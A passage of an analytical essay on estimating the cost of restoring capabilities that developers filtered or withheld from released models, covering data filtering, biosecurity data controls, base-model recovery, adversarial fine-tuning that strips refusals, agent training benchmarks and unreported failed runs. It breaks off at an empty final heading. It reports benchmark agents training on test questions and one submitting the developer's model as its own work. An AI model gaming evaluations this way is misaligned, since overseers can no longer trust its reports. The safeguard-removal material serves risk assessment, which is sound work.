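The 64-million-parameter model had learned a good deal without any in-check targets, though it still put about half its probability on moves that left the king in check. When Marosi and Antal looked only at legal replies, the one the model rated most probable was the move actually played in 64% of positions, against 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. The returned examples hardly changed the ranking of legal replies. They mostly taught the model to avoid moves that left the king in check, which is closer to Anole's repair of an output layer than to learning chess.

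Leaving check out of the training text made surprisingly little difference. Models trained only on games without any checks ranked the played move first 65 to 68% of the time. A developer who filters out every example of a skill may therefore leave much of the skill in place.

The examples have to be of the right kind. Marosi and Antal gave one of these models 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which a player can never block. Its probability of making a legal move against knight checks rose from 0.57 to 0.90. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35. Reporting the data as "3,072 examples of escaping check" would give the right number but omit the important fact that none of the examples showed a block.

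### From chess to a programming language

The same method produces a more complicated result for a skill people might pay for. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model on web text after filtering out about 97% of the documents containing Rust, a programming language. They then continued training on unfiltered text, of which about 0.22% was Rust, and measured how well the model predicted Rust terms. The table shows how much text it took to close the gap with a model trained without filtering. The Rust counts are estimated as 0.22% of that text.

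| Share of gap closed | Tokens after the return | Rust tokens among them | Share of tokens needed from initialization | Same share, counting Rust that the filter missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 9.4 million | 21,000 | 2.1% | 28% |
| Three quarters | 40 million | 89,000 | 3.4% | 13% |
| Nine tenths | 341 million | 760,000 | 13% | 18% |

The last column is much higher because the filter had let through about 259,000 Rust tokens before the return, twelve times as many as the model needed afterward to close half the gap. A restorer doesn't have to supply those tokens, since the developer left them in. But a developer with a better filter shouldn't expect the restoration figure to be as low as 2.1%. In chess, models that had kept 3% of the in-check targets needed only a quarter as much training after the return as models that had kept none.

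The filtered model recovered the ability to write working code later than the ability to predict terms. At the start of retraining, its Rust programs compiled 18% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After 126 million tokens, it had closed more than three quarters of the gap in predicting terms, but its programs still compiled only 20% of the time. That rate reached 37% after 500 million tokens.

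Marosi and Antal compare this with the result in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, or 0.055% of their pretraining. The Rust run used 500 million tokens, equal to 13% of its model's earlier training, but it had much less relevant data than the *Deep Ignorance* test. Only about 1.1 million of its tokens were Rust, equal to 0.03% of the earlier training, while O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on papers about the withheld subject. A shortage of relevant text is therefore unlikely to explain why the biology models resisted fine-tuning. Rust may be easier to pick up from other programming languages, or a difference in the two teams' training methods may explain the results.

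### The data-response curve

A data-response curve can test whether examples were what the restorer lacked, which a count of examples alone can't show. The curve plots the score against the number of distinct examples at fixed compute. Runs with fewer examples repeat each one more often to keep compute equal.

If the curve is still rising at the number of examples the restorer has, more data would help. If it is flat, varying the compute with the examples held fixed shows whether a longer run would help. If neither more data nor more compute helps, the restorer probably needs a better method. Anole seems to have needed one, since 30,000 extra images did not noticeably improve it but a different training objective did.

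A small data set can supply a much longer training run if its examples are repeated. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), models could train on the same examples up to 64 times before they began to overfit, getting worse on new examples while still improving on the old ones. On that evidence, a run of 64 million tokens might need only a million tokens of unique data. Training on one example 64 times still teaches a model less than 64 different examples would, and the curve shows how much less.

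Marosi and Antal ran something close to this test when they returned only a tenth of the withheld targets. To learn a point of English grammar (choosing "is" or "are"), models with 300 million parameters needed 2.3 to 2.6% of the tokens required from initialization, compared with 1.8 to 2.6% when all the targets were returned. Using far fewer examples took hardly any more compute, so the number of examples was not the limiting factor.

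In chess, when only a tenth of the targets were returned, models that had never trained on the skill reached the required score in 5 of 13 cases. Models that had learned the skill and then lost it, through unlearning or lack of practice, reached it in 51 of 52, though half of those already had that score when the targets were returned. With all the targets returned and the same starting score, models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as those that had lost it. This suggests that data should get the most weight when a developer has filtered a capability out, and much less when the developer has trained it away.

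Needing far more data to restore a capability may not stop anyone if each example is cheap. *DETER* (2026) reports on a method that suppresses a subject during pretraining, and measures its durability in tokens of medical text from PubMed. For a model with about a billion parameters, undoing the suppression took about 20 times as much of this text as undoing ordinary filtering. PubMed is public, so the extra text would cost very little. If the text had been scarce, needing 20 times as much could have made restoration impossible.

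### Controlling access to the data

If examples are what restorers lack, a government could make restoration harder by controlling them. Bloomfield and colleagues propose this for data on pathogens. They argue that computing and coding skills are now widely accessible, while biological data is still relatively expensive to produce and takes expertise. They say that controlling the data needed for fine-tuning would also reduce the worry about releasing model weights openly.

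Their proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers the sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants) and requires managed access. Level 2 covers data on traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics among animals, and adds identity checks. Level 3 covers data on traits such as transmissibility in viruses that infect humans, and requires approval for each use. Level 4 covers data on variants more dangerous than the natural virus and requires screening in advance. *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode on the proposal, puts the restricted share at an estimated 1% of biological data.

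At the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure system where they bring their code to the data and take away only checked results. They could not export the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. In the cost formula, the price would be infinite for a restorer without approval. An approved restorer would have to wait and could not publish the restored model.

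Experiments on protein models give this some support. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data from a family of viruses to perform well on that family and did not readily generalise from others, so withholding the data should work if nobody can get it elsewhere.

One objection is that people can often get the data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes how the NIH has pushed researchers to share data. In 2007, the NIH dropped the $500,000 grant threshold for its sharing policy on one kind of genetic study. High-risk data can't be recalled once it is on the open web, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). The viral sequences used to restore the protein models were already public.

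Bloomfield and colleagues accept this and would apply the rules only to newly created data. Their proposal could not have prevented the $79 restoration described earlier. It could mostly protect laboratory measurements that nobody has made yet, such as how particular mutations change a virus's behaviour. They assume that dangerous capabilities depend on such measurements because sequences alone reveal too little about what a virus does. But they also point out that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that their levels would need revision if models can generalise well enough from sequences.

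Marosi and Antal's results make that caveat more serious. If the number of examples a model needs keeps falling as models improve, a leak that is harmless today could be enough to restore the capability in a few years. Chess is an easy case, though, since the rules for moving pieces are the same in and out of check. Nobody has shown that general progress can replace laboratory measurements to a similar extent. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, considers it an open question whether controls could stop at data on human pathogens or would have to cover more.

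Data restrictions would also burden legitimate researchers. Trusted research environments are expensive, especially those with enough processors to train AI, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared one that small laboratories could use. They also want guaranteed deadlines for decisions, a right of appeal, and no restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak.

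The outbreak exception may be the hardest part to get right. A 2026 blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, notes that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and that Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions in those weeks, before anyone knew how far the virus would spread.

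## The case for counting expertise

Someone with a rented GPU and the right examples still has to decide what to train and how. A released model can be trained in a huge number of ways, most of which would fail. People who favor counting expertise argue that the final run takes little compute because someone already knew which run to make. Anole's training, for example, took 4 GPU-hours after four specialists had traced the fault to the output layer.

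A small compute figure may partly reflect scarce skill, because an expert looks for the smallest change that will restore the capability. A developer could easily misread the figure as evidence that anyone can restore it. The more of the skill other people can learn from a paper and its code, the less misleading the figure is.

### Tacit knowledge

The term tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, and the sociologist Harry Collins looked for examples of it in physics laboratories. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he studied British groups trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defense laboratory had announced in 1970. Articles describing the laser were available, but Collins found that every group that built a working one had been in contact with people who had already done so. Talking to someone who knew the laser only second-hand was not enough,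 and even direct contact sometimes failed.

Laser builders didn't realize they had some of the necessary knowledge. Collins later gave the example of an electrical lead that had to be short for the laser to work. Early builders had kept it short without knowing that this mattered, so they couldn't have mentioned it in an article.

The comparison with AI models is weaker here, because software records some of this knowledge automatically. A published training script contains every setting, including those its author never thought about, and it runs much the same way on another team's processors. But this helps only people who repeat a restoration, because whoever restores a capability first has no script to copy.

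In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi concluded that the skill of designing nuclear weapons could be lost if nobody passed it on, and that a later generation would then have to reinvent the weapons instead of copying them. They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who described their work as a matter of judgment that newcomers learned over years alongside experienced colleagues. Computer programs helped, but people needed the same judgment to use them well.

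Another argument for counting expertise comes from the history of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union and Britain each took longer to build their first atomic bomb than the United States had, although Soviet spies had obtained detailed descriptions and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. If written information were the main input, the later projects should have been faster. But both countries were recovering from a ruinous war and had to build an industry to produce the materials, so the delays alone are weak evidence about the importance of skill.

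### The Nth Country Experiment

In an experiment that began in May 1964, the laboratory at Livermore, California, measured expertise more directly. It wanted to know whether a country without nuclear weapons could design one from public information, so it gave the task to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. One later left and a third physicist replaced him. None of the three had access to classified material.

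The laboratory's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967) puts the effort at about three person-years, or about 6,000 working hours, over roughly two and a half calendar years. The laboratory's experts apparently judged the resulting design credible, although the public version of the report is heavily redacted.

This is a much better measurement than any available for restored AI models. The organizers fixed the starting skill, limited the sources, set a goal and counted the time. They also chose people who lacked the specific skill needed, so the 6,000 hours include the time they spent learning it.

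The experiment has serious limits, though. It had only one team, so nobody knows whether another pair would have needed half the time or failed. The participants were new to weapons design but not to physics. They only had to produce a design on paper, not obtain materials or build anything, and much of the tacit knowledge in a weapons program may lie in those steps.

They also had help that a real beginner would lack. When they wanted an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory sent back results without telling them whether these came from tests or calculations. Experienced designers were therefore checking their ideas against real test results or good estimates of them.

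The experiment counts against the strongest version of the tacit-knowledge argument, since newcomers reached a credible design without an apprenticeship. It is compatible with a weaker version, in which beginners can replace experience with time if they get reliable feedback. People restoring a model can usually get that feedback within minutes or hours by running a benchmark after each attempt, whereas the builder of a laser that doesn't work has few clues about why. Expertise should therefore matter less for restoring image generation than for restoring a capability that takes weeks of laboratory work to test.

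### One researcher and a missing base model

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. It withheld the base versions, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained to reason in steps, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Researchers often want base models because their output is more varied and easier to relate to the training data.

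Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris published *gpt-oss-20b-base*, a version of the smaller model that continues any text it receives. He trained 60,162,048 parameters, or 0.3% of the total. VentureBeat (2025) reported that he used about 20,000 documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and that training took four days on eight H200 processors. That is 768 GPU-hours, or about $3,800 at $5 per GPU-hour.

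Morris was a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, a researcher at Meta and a former resident at Google Brain. His earlier papers included *Language Model Inversion* (2023), on recovering a hidden prompt from a model's output probabilities, so he already had experience extracting unpublished information from models.

Morris first tried to bring out the base model's behavior with prompts, which didn't work. After a conversation with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, he came to treat the problem as a small correction. If most of what the model had learned in pretraining was still in its weights, changing a few of them might be enough.

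The value of that conversation is hard to measure. It might count as an hour of labor, but a restorer who doesn't know anyone like Schulman could need weeks to replace the advice, or very little time if the idea is easy to find in published work. The episode resembles the personal contact that Collins found behind every working laser, but a single case can't show that the contact was necessary.

Morris also told VentureBeat that the standard software for training this kind of model crashed frequently, and he wrote his own program to save progress often and skip batches of data that might exceed the processors' memory.

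An operation count suggests how much the tools cost him. The model's published description gives 1,500 steps of 16 documents, each at most 8,192 tokens long, so the run processed at most 197 million tokens. The model uses about 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The usual formula then gives an upper estimate of

$$6 \times (3.6 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.97 \times 10^{8}) \approx 4.3 \times 10^{18}$$

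operations, or about 4.3 exaFLOPs. At 34% of peak speed, an H200 would finish this in about three and a half hours. Morris's run took more than 200 times as long in GPU-hours.

Part of the difference may be time lost to crashes and restarts, and the formula leaves out some of the work. But better training software would very likely have cut the bill from thousands of dollars to tens. A GPU-hour figure may therefore include compute that the restorer would have saved with better engineering.

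### Whether Morris recovered the base model

In response to critics, Morris said that he had not recovered the original weights. His claim was that he had recovered the base model's distribution "with some error". The distribution is the set of probabilities that a model gives to every possible next token in every context. If p is the withheld model's distribution and q the restored model's, one standard measure of the error is

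$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t} p(t \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(t \mid x)}{q(t \mid x)}\right]$$

where x is a passage of text and t a possible next token. D is zero if the two models always agree. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate it, because the calculation requires p.

The available evidence is less direct. The published examples show the model continuing short prompts as if they came from web pages. When asked for the capital of France, for example, it lists more quiz questions. Morris also found that it could reproduce passages from three of the six copyrighted books he tried. Since he trained it on only about 20,000 web documents, it probably learned those passages during OpenAI's pretraining, which suggests that some of the original knowledge survived.

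Neither observation shows that q is close to p. A model trained on web documents will learn to write like them, but OpenAI had pretrained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The restored model might write convincing blog posts and still differ from the real base model on code. It also kept traces of the later training, and sometimes behaved like a polite assistant again when prompted in a chat format.

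For now, "a base-style model" is a safer description than "the base model". Researchers could test the method on a model family whose developer has published both the base and the further-trained versions, by comparing the restored base with the real one. VentureBeat reported that Morris planned similar work on Alibaba's Qwen models. A close match there would make his claim about gpt-oss more credible, although OpenAI's further training may have changed its model more than Alibaba's did.

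The restoration also covers only one of the things OpenAI withheld. OpenAI had filtered material on hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, so even a perfect copy of the base model would lack it.

### An adversary with a job description

Most restoration papers do not report how skilled the restorer was. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) specified this in advance in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They worked at OpenAI, and before the release of gpt-oss they fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to learn how dangerous a determined outsider could make it in those fields.

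Wallace and colleagues assume an adversary who has technical expertise and knows machine learning. The adversary can collect data on the harmful subject, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers), and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on GPU time. They also assume that the adversary lacks the expertise and compute to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

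The size of that budget makes the assumption about skill more important than it first appears. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives a rental price of $2.50 to $3 an hour, which puts the total at $5.3 million to $6.3 million. An adversary with a budget near the top of the seven-figure range could pay for the successful training run. It would still need money for the unsuccessful ones, but it would differ from a developer chiefly in not knowing how to do the work.

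Wallace and colleagues used the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They could also use internal data sets, some of which an outsider could not get. They note that building certain data sets probably takes more expertise than a novice has. The paper lists five authors, who thank four other colleagues for help with the training alone. So their experiment estimates, as they intended, what a very strong team could do in a limited project.

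Even this team got limited results. On OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned model generally scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In biology, much of the gain came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. In cybersecurity, fine-tuning helped very little, and the model usually failed for general reasons such as poor time management and stopping too soon.

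A strong team's failure suggests that weaker teams with the same resources would also fail. This evidence is limited, because Wallace and colleagues say that their data sets were small and their supporting software simple, and a later team might find a better method. If they had succeeded, a developer would have learned very little about ordinary restorers. They tested only one level of skill, so their results cannot be used to estimate how quickly the danger falls as skill decreases.

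The paper's description of the adversary is also hard to reuse. "Technical expertise" could mean two years of experience or fifteen. The paper gives a range for the GPU budget but no staff hours, so another group couldn't tell whether it had assembled an equivalent team.

### Measuring expertise

Hours by skill level are the simplest measure. The restorer sorts the people on the project into levels and records the time each spent. The labor term in the cost formula then becomes

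$$\text{labor cost} = \sum_{k} w_k H_k$$

where H_k is the number of hours worked by people at level k and w_k is their wage. The levels should refer to something checkable, such as whether a person has trained a model of this size before.

Logging hours by skill level takes little effort, and a team could start tomorrow. But the log records only what one successful team used, so it can't show whether less skilled people would have succeeded. It also counts every hour at a given skill level the same. Morris's conversation with Schulman would appear as one hour of expert time, however much work it saved.

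Success rates answer the question about less skilled people. An organizer recruits people at several levels of experience, gives them the same task and counts how many reach the recovery threshold. Suppose that a share p of the people at one level succeed within T hours, at a wage w. If every attempt uses all the time, the expected labor cost of one success is

$$\frac{w\,T}{p}$$

In a hypothetical example, an expert who earns $150 an hour and has an 80% chance of success in 100 hours costs an average of $18,750 per success. A novice who earns $25 an hour and has a 5% chance in the same time costs $50,000. If the novice has no chance of success, no amount of novice labor is enough, which can't be seen from hourly wages alone.

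The drawback is that this requires many people. If 12 novices try and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 22%, at the 95% confidence level. Finding 12 qualified people is also hard. Wallace and colleagues recruited 12 for one of their biology tests. Each had a relevant doctorate and at least a year of laboratory experience, which is the kind of detail about expertise needed here. But those experts answered questions about laboratory protocols, which takes far less time than restoring a model.

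Measuring time to success gives more information from the same number of people. Everyone receives the same toolkit of model, examples, processors, software and instructions, and the organizer records how long each person takes to reach the threshold. People who never reach it must stay in the results as "not within the time limit", since leaving them out would make the task look quicker than it is. Fixing the toolkit matters because, as Morris's run suggests, differences in software can outweigh differences in skill. But an organizer who supplies the right toolkit may already have revealed part of the answer, such as which component needs repair.

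Measuring the time needed to restore the capability with only the released model and public software would help estimate the first-time cost. Adding the published method would bring the result closer to the repeat cost. The difference between the two times would directly estimate how much time is saved by knowing which run to make.

### Buying the skill from an AI agent

All of this assumes that people supply the skilled hours. AI agents, which write code, run it and act on the results with little supervision, may let a restorer rent that skill as they would rent a GPU. If agents can do the whole job, the expertise term becomes another computing cost, and there is little reason to count it separately.

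Rank and colleagues built a benchmark that comes close to testing this. In PostTrainBench, an agent receives a small base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, a target test and ten hours on one H100. It has internet access but must find its own training code and data, then return a model that does well on the test. The task is roughly the reverse of Morris's, because the agent starts with a base model and tries to add what the developer's later training would have added. The benchmark compares the agent's models with the developers' own finished versions.

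The table shows the average score over four base models and seven tests. The base models score about 7.5 without any examples in the prompt, and the official versions score about 51.1. The last column gives the share of that gap each agent closed. The first three scores come from Rank and colleagues, and the last two from *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper on a system of cooperating agents.

| Agent | Score | Share of gap closed |
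|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, released September 2025 | 9.9 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, released November 2025 | 17.1 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex | 36.2 | 66% |
| TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0 | 72% |

Progress has been rapid over little more than a year. But putting a few worked examples in the prompt raises the base models to 18.1 without any training, so the early gains are less impressive than they look, and only the later scores are clearly above that level. Results also vary widely between tests. TrainExplorer reached 92% on a test of calling software functions, where the official models scored 85%, but 11% on competition mathematics, where the official models scored 29%.

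In one run that Rank and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.5 worked for 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees. Including the processor, the total was about $30, far less than an engineer would charge for a full day's work.

In the same run, the agent began by training on 203,178 examples, which would have taken nearly 15 hours in a ten-hour contest. It lost almost six hours before the job timed out. An experienced engineer would probably have noticed the problem within minutes. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed several errors and finished with a model that solved 37% of a set of programming problems, up from none.

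Choosing a method seems harder for agents than carrying one out. The benchmark's website, *PostTrainBench*, reports that all agents defaulted to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy good answers, and put their effort into improving data and settings. TrainExplorer's developers call this strategy lock-in. They found their system changed strategy 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Anthropic's Claude Code.

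TrainExplorer does better partly because people gave it a way to choose what to try. It searches a library of more than 300 research papers, then changes one part of the training at a time to isolate the effect of each change. On the smallest base model, the full system scored 37.8. It scored 32.5 without the planning stage that uses the library and 34.2 without the one-change rule. People can evidently put some of the judgment that a student might learn from a supervisor into papers and rules an agent can follow.

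Engineers can also build their own experience into the tools. According to the same paper, GPT-5.4 scored 19.0 in Codex and 26.9 in AutoTrainess, whose interface incorporates human training expertise. Users of that interface don't need the skill its designers had. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates practice tasks so that the skill can become part of a model's weights. If the approach works well, expertise, like a restored model, could be expensive to produce the first time and nearly free to copy.

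PostTrainBench cannot yet show how many skilled human hours an agent replaces. It compares agents' work with companies' official models, which took thousands of GPU-hours and had to be good at many things besides one test. Some of the remaining gap is therefore due to compute. A better comparison would give engineers at several skill levels the same ten hours and the same processor.

The scores also depend on the agents following the rules. Some agents trained on the test questions, and one submitted the developer's official model as its work after its own attempts failed. Submitting the official model counts as cheating on the benchmark, but using it would be a sensible choice for someone actually trying to restore a withheld capability.

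### What agents do in a research laboratory

Evidence from actual research work supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that when researchers gave the company's agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

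A restoration usually involves several such tasks. If it required five, and an agent had a 46% chance of success on each, the agent would complete all five unaided about 2% of the time. One retry for each task would raise this to about 18%, assuming that failures are obvious and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Real tasks aren't independent in this way, but the calculation shows why a person who steps in occasionally can still greatly improve the chance of success.

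eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers an earlier OpenAI report, notes that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention over the previous six months. High-level planning was only a small part of what the agents did. The researchers had also chosen which tasks to hand over, presumably ones they thought agents could manage.

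AI help can also be expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and that the heaviest users reached about $23,000. Ten days at the median rate would cost $24,000, about six times the price of Morris's GPU time. A restorer working on a smaller problem might need far less, but counting only the processors used for training would leave out this cost.

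Independent testing suggests judgment is still the models' weak point. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. They are newer than most of the models in the PostTrainBench results, so this weakness persists in the latest releases.

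The case for counting expertise may not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Agents can probably supply most of the skill needed to repeat a restoration from a published method. They can also do much of the coding and testing in a first restoration, but it is less certain that they can find the method. The Anole group made its largest improvement by replacing its original training objective. Most of the evidence so far suggests that an agent would have been more likely to keep adjusting the original one.

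## The case for counting the whole project, including failed attempts

Each time a person or an agent adjusts the wrong training objective, the cost of the project rises. Restorers usually report only the cost of the run that worked. The alternative is to count the whole project, from the first crashed job to the finished model. A broader version also counts what other groups spent on failed attempts to restore the same capability.

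### Why failures go unreported

Researchers write papers to describe methods that work, so they report the settings of the successful run and little about the others. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) checked fifty randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of settings tried. The sample is old and covers one field, but the practice continues. In an appendix to *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, for example, Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) report roughly 71 hours of training on one graphics card and note that this excludes exploratory runs.

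Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, use a simple formula for the computing cost of a research result R:

$$\text{Cost}(R) \propto E \cdot D \cdot H$$

where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the number of examples and H is the number of experiments. They observe that researchers usually report the cost of one pass through E and D and leave out H. The GPU-hour figures for restorations mostly do the same.

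Hobbyists have even less reason to keep records. The developer who rebuilt a missing encoder for the speech model Bark did keep a log, but someone who restores a model over a few weekends may not remember how many runs it took. People who give up usually publish nothing, since they have no model to share and little to gain from announcing a failure. Nobody seems to have surveyed either group, so the amount of unreported work is unknown.

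A low figure also draws more attention. "Restored for eight dollars" makes a better headline than "restored by four people in six weeks", even when both are true. Restorers may report only the cost of the final run without intending to mislead anyone, because that run is the easiest part to measure.

### The arithmetic of failure

The earlier formula for the expected labor cost of a success, wT/p, extends to everything a restorer spends. Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The chance that the first success comes on attempt n is (1 − p)^(n−1) × p, and the average number of attempts is 1/p. Expected spending is therefore

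$$\mathbb{E}[\text{spending}] = \frac{c}{p}$$

If each run costs $80 and succeeds with probability 0.05, a restorer will on average need 20 attempts and spend $1,600. The $80 is about what it cost to restore the largest protein model described earlier. The team that restored it used a standard method whose success rate was probably much higher, so the 0.05 is only an illustration.

The total spent would vary widely around the average. One in twenty restorers would succeed on the first attempt, and about half would succeed within 14 attempts, for $1,120 or less. But 36% would still not have succeeded after 20 attempts, and one in ten would need to spend more than $3,600. Restorers who reported only the final run would all report $80, whatever their total.

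The formula assumes that a failure costs as much as a success, which is often too pessimistic because people stop bad runs early. If a success costs c_s and a failure costs c_f, expected spending is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{spending}] = c_s + \frac{1-p}{p}\,c_f$$

*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) provides rare evidence on how much less compute failed runs use. It draws on detailed logs from Kyutai, the AI lab that developed Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations. Of 3,534 training runs, 1,472 (42%) failed because of bugs, bad settings or unsuitable designs. These failed runs used only about 10% of the compute, so on average they each used roughly a sixth as much as the other runs did.

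At that ratio, each failure in the $80 example costs about $13, and expected spending falls from $1,600 to about $330, still four times the price of the final run. Labor costs don't fall in the same way, since preparing an attempt takes time even if the run crashes after a minute. At two hours per attempt and $50 an hour, 20 attempts would add $2,000.

A constant success rate is also a strong assumption, because people usually learn from failures. If the chance of success starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points after each failure, a restorer needs only 5.3 attempts on average, which would cost about $420 at $80 each.

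Uncertainty about the difficulty of the task pushes the other way. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.09 or 0.01, and the restorer doesn't know which. The average is still 0.05, but expected spending is now

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{80}{0.09} + \frac{80}{0.01}\right) \approx 4{,}400$$

dollars, because the hard case is so expensive.

### Abandoned projects as censored data

When a medical study ends, some patients are still alive. The researchers know these patients survived at least as long as the study followed them, but not how much longer they will live. Statisticians call such observations censored. Leaving these patients out would make the disease look deadlier than it is.

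An abandoned restoration is censored in the same way. If a group stops after spending $2,000, restoring the capability would have cost that group more than that, but nobody knows how much more. Such groups have to stay in the count, just as people who run out of time have to be counted in a test of skill.

Suppose ten groups try to restore the same capability. Two succeed after spending $500 each, and eight give up after spending $2,000 each. Only the successful groups publish, so the mean published cost is $500. But the ten groups spent $17,000, which is $8,500 per success.

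As an account of past spending, the $8,500 needs no assumptions. Using it to predict what the next group will spend requires assuming that every dollar has the same chance of bringing success, whichever group spends it and however much that group has already spent. Call this chance λ. A group that succeeds after spending x contributes a factor of λe^(−λx) to the likelihood of the data, and a group that stops at x contributes e^(−λx). For s successes and total spending T, the likelihood is

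$$L(\lambda) = \lambda^{s} e^{-\lambda T}$$

This is highest when λ = s/T, so the best estimate of expected spending per success is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} = \frac{T}{s} = \frac{17{,}000}{2} = 8{,}500$$

Two successes are very little evidence, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly $2,400 to $70,000.

The constant-rate assumption also looks doubtful in this example. The ten groups each spent an initial $500, or $5,000 in total, and two of them succeeded. The other eight then spent $12,000 more without succeeding. If every dollar were equally likely to produce a success, the chance of both successes falling within the first $5,000 would be only about 9%.

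Perhaps the two successful groups had something the others lacked, such as paired data or an experienced engineer. Restoration would then cost about $500 for a group with that advantage and an unknown amount for everyone else, possibly more than any of them could pay. In that case, $8,500 would not be a good estimate of the cost for either.

The main practical difficulty is that outsiders don't know how many groups gave up. Each additional abandoned project of the same size would raise spending per success by $1,000. Someone who has seen only the two successful papers can't tell whether spending per success was $500, with no abandoned projects, or $20,500, with twenty.

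### Estimating the size of a search

Within a single project, a restorer can often estimate the success rate from the scores of earlier runs. Dodge and colleagues proposed a way to do this for hyperparameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Suppose a researcher has tried many randomly chosen settings and kept every score. The expected best score after n trials is then

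$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_{v} v\left(\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\right)$$

where V is the score of one trial, V*_n is the best of n scores, and P̂ is the share of recorded trials that meet the condition. The chance that all n trials score v or less is P̂(V ≤ v)^n. Subtracting the chance that they all score below v leaves the chance that the best score is exactly v.

Suppose a restorer makes ten attempts, of which nine score 0.10 and one scores 0.39. A paper would probably report 0.39. The formula gives an expected score of 0.13 for one random attempt and an expected best score of about 0.22 for five. The records also give a success rate, p, for any recovery threshold. One attempt in ten reached 0.39, so p for that threshold is about 0.1.

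Dodge and colleagues compared two text classifiers this way, trying 50 random settings for each. With fewer than 10 trials, a simple statistical model had the higher expected score, but with more trials a neural network overtook it. Restoration methods could differ in the same way, so a method that gives the best result after a long search may be a poor choice for someone who can make only three attempts.

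They also used the method to estimate the size of searches that other researchers had left out of their papers. For BiDAF, a question-answering model, they needed 55 trials and 18 GPU-days before the expected best score matched the published one. Each trial took about 8 GPU-hours, so counting only the final run would have left out more than 98% of the search. But they suspect that BiDAF's developers tuned it by hand, drawing on earlier experience, which may have taken far fewer runs.

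The formula assumes independent random trials, so it does not suit a search in which people choose each setting after seeing the last result. The formula also depends on the range of settings the researcher considers. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that it is often impossible to measure how much past experience has narrowed this range.

The estimate is also too low on average whenever n is greater than one and the scores vary, as *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves. The paper's corrected version averages the best score over every possible set of n different trials. In the example above, it gives 0.245 for five attempts instead of 0.22. For restoration, the uncorrected formula would overstate how long the search needs to be.

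The usual confidence interval around the estimate is also unreliable. In simulations with 50 recorded trials, Tang and colleagues found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time at n = 20. For a restorer with ten or twenty runs, the expected score is a rough guide.

### What AI developers spend before the final run

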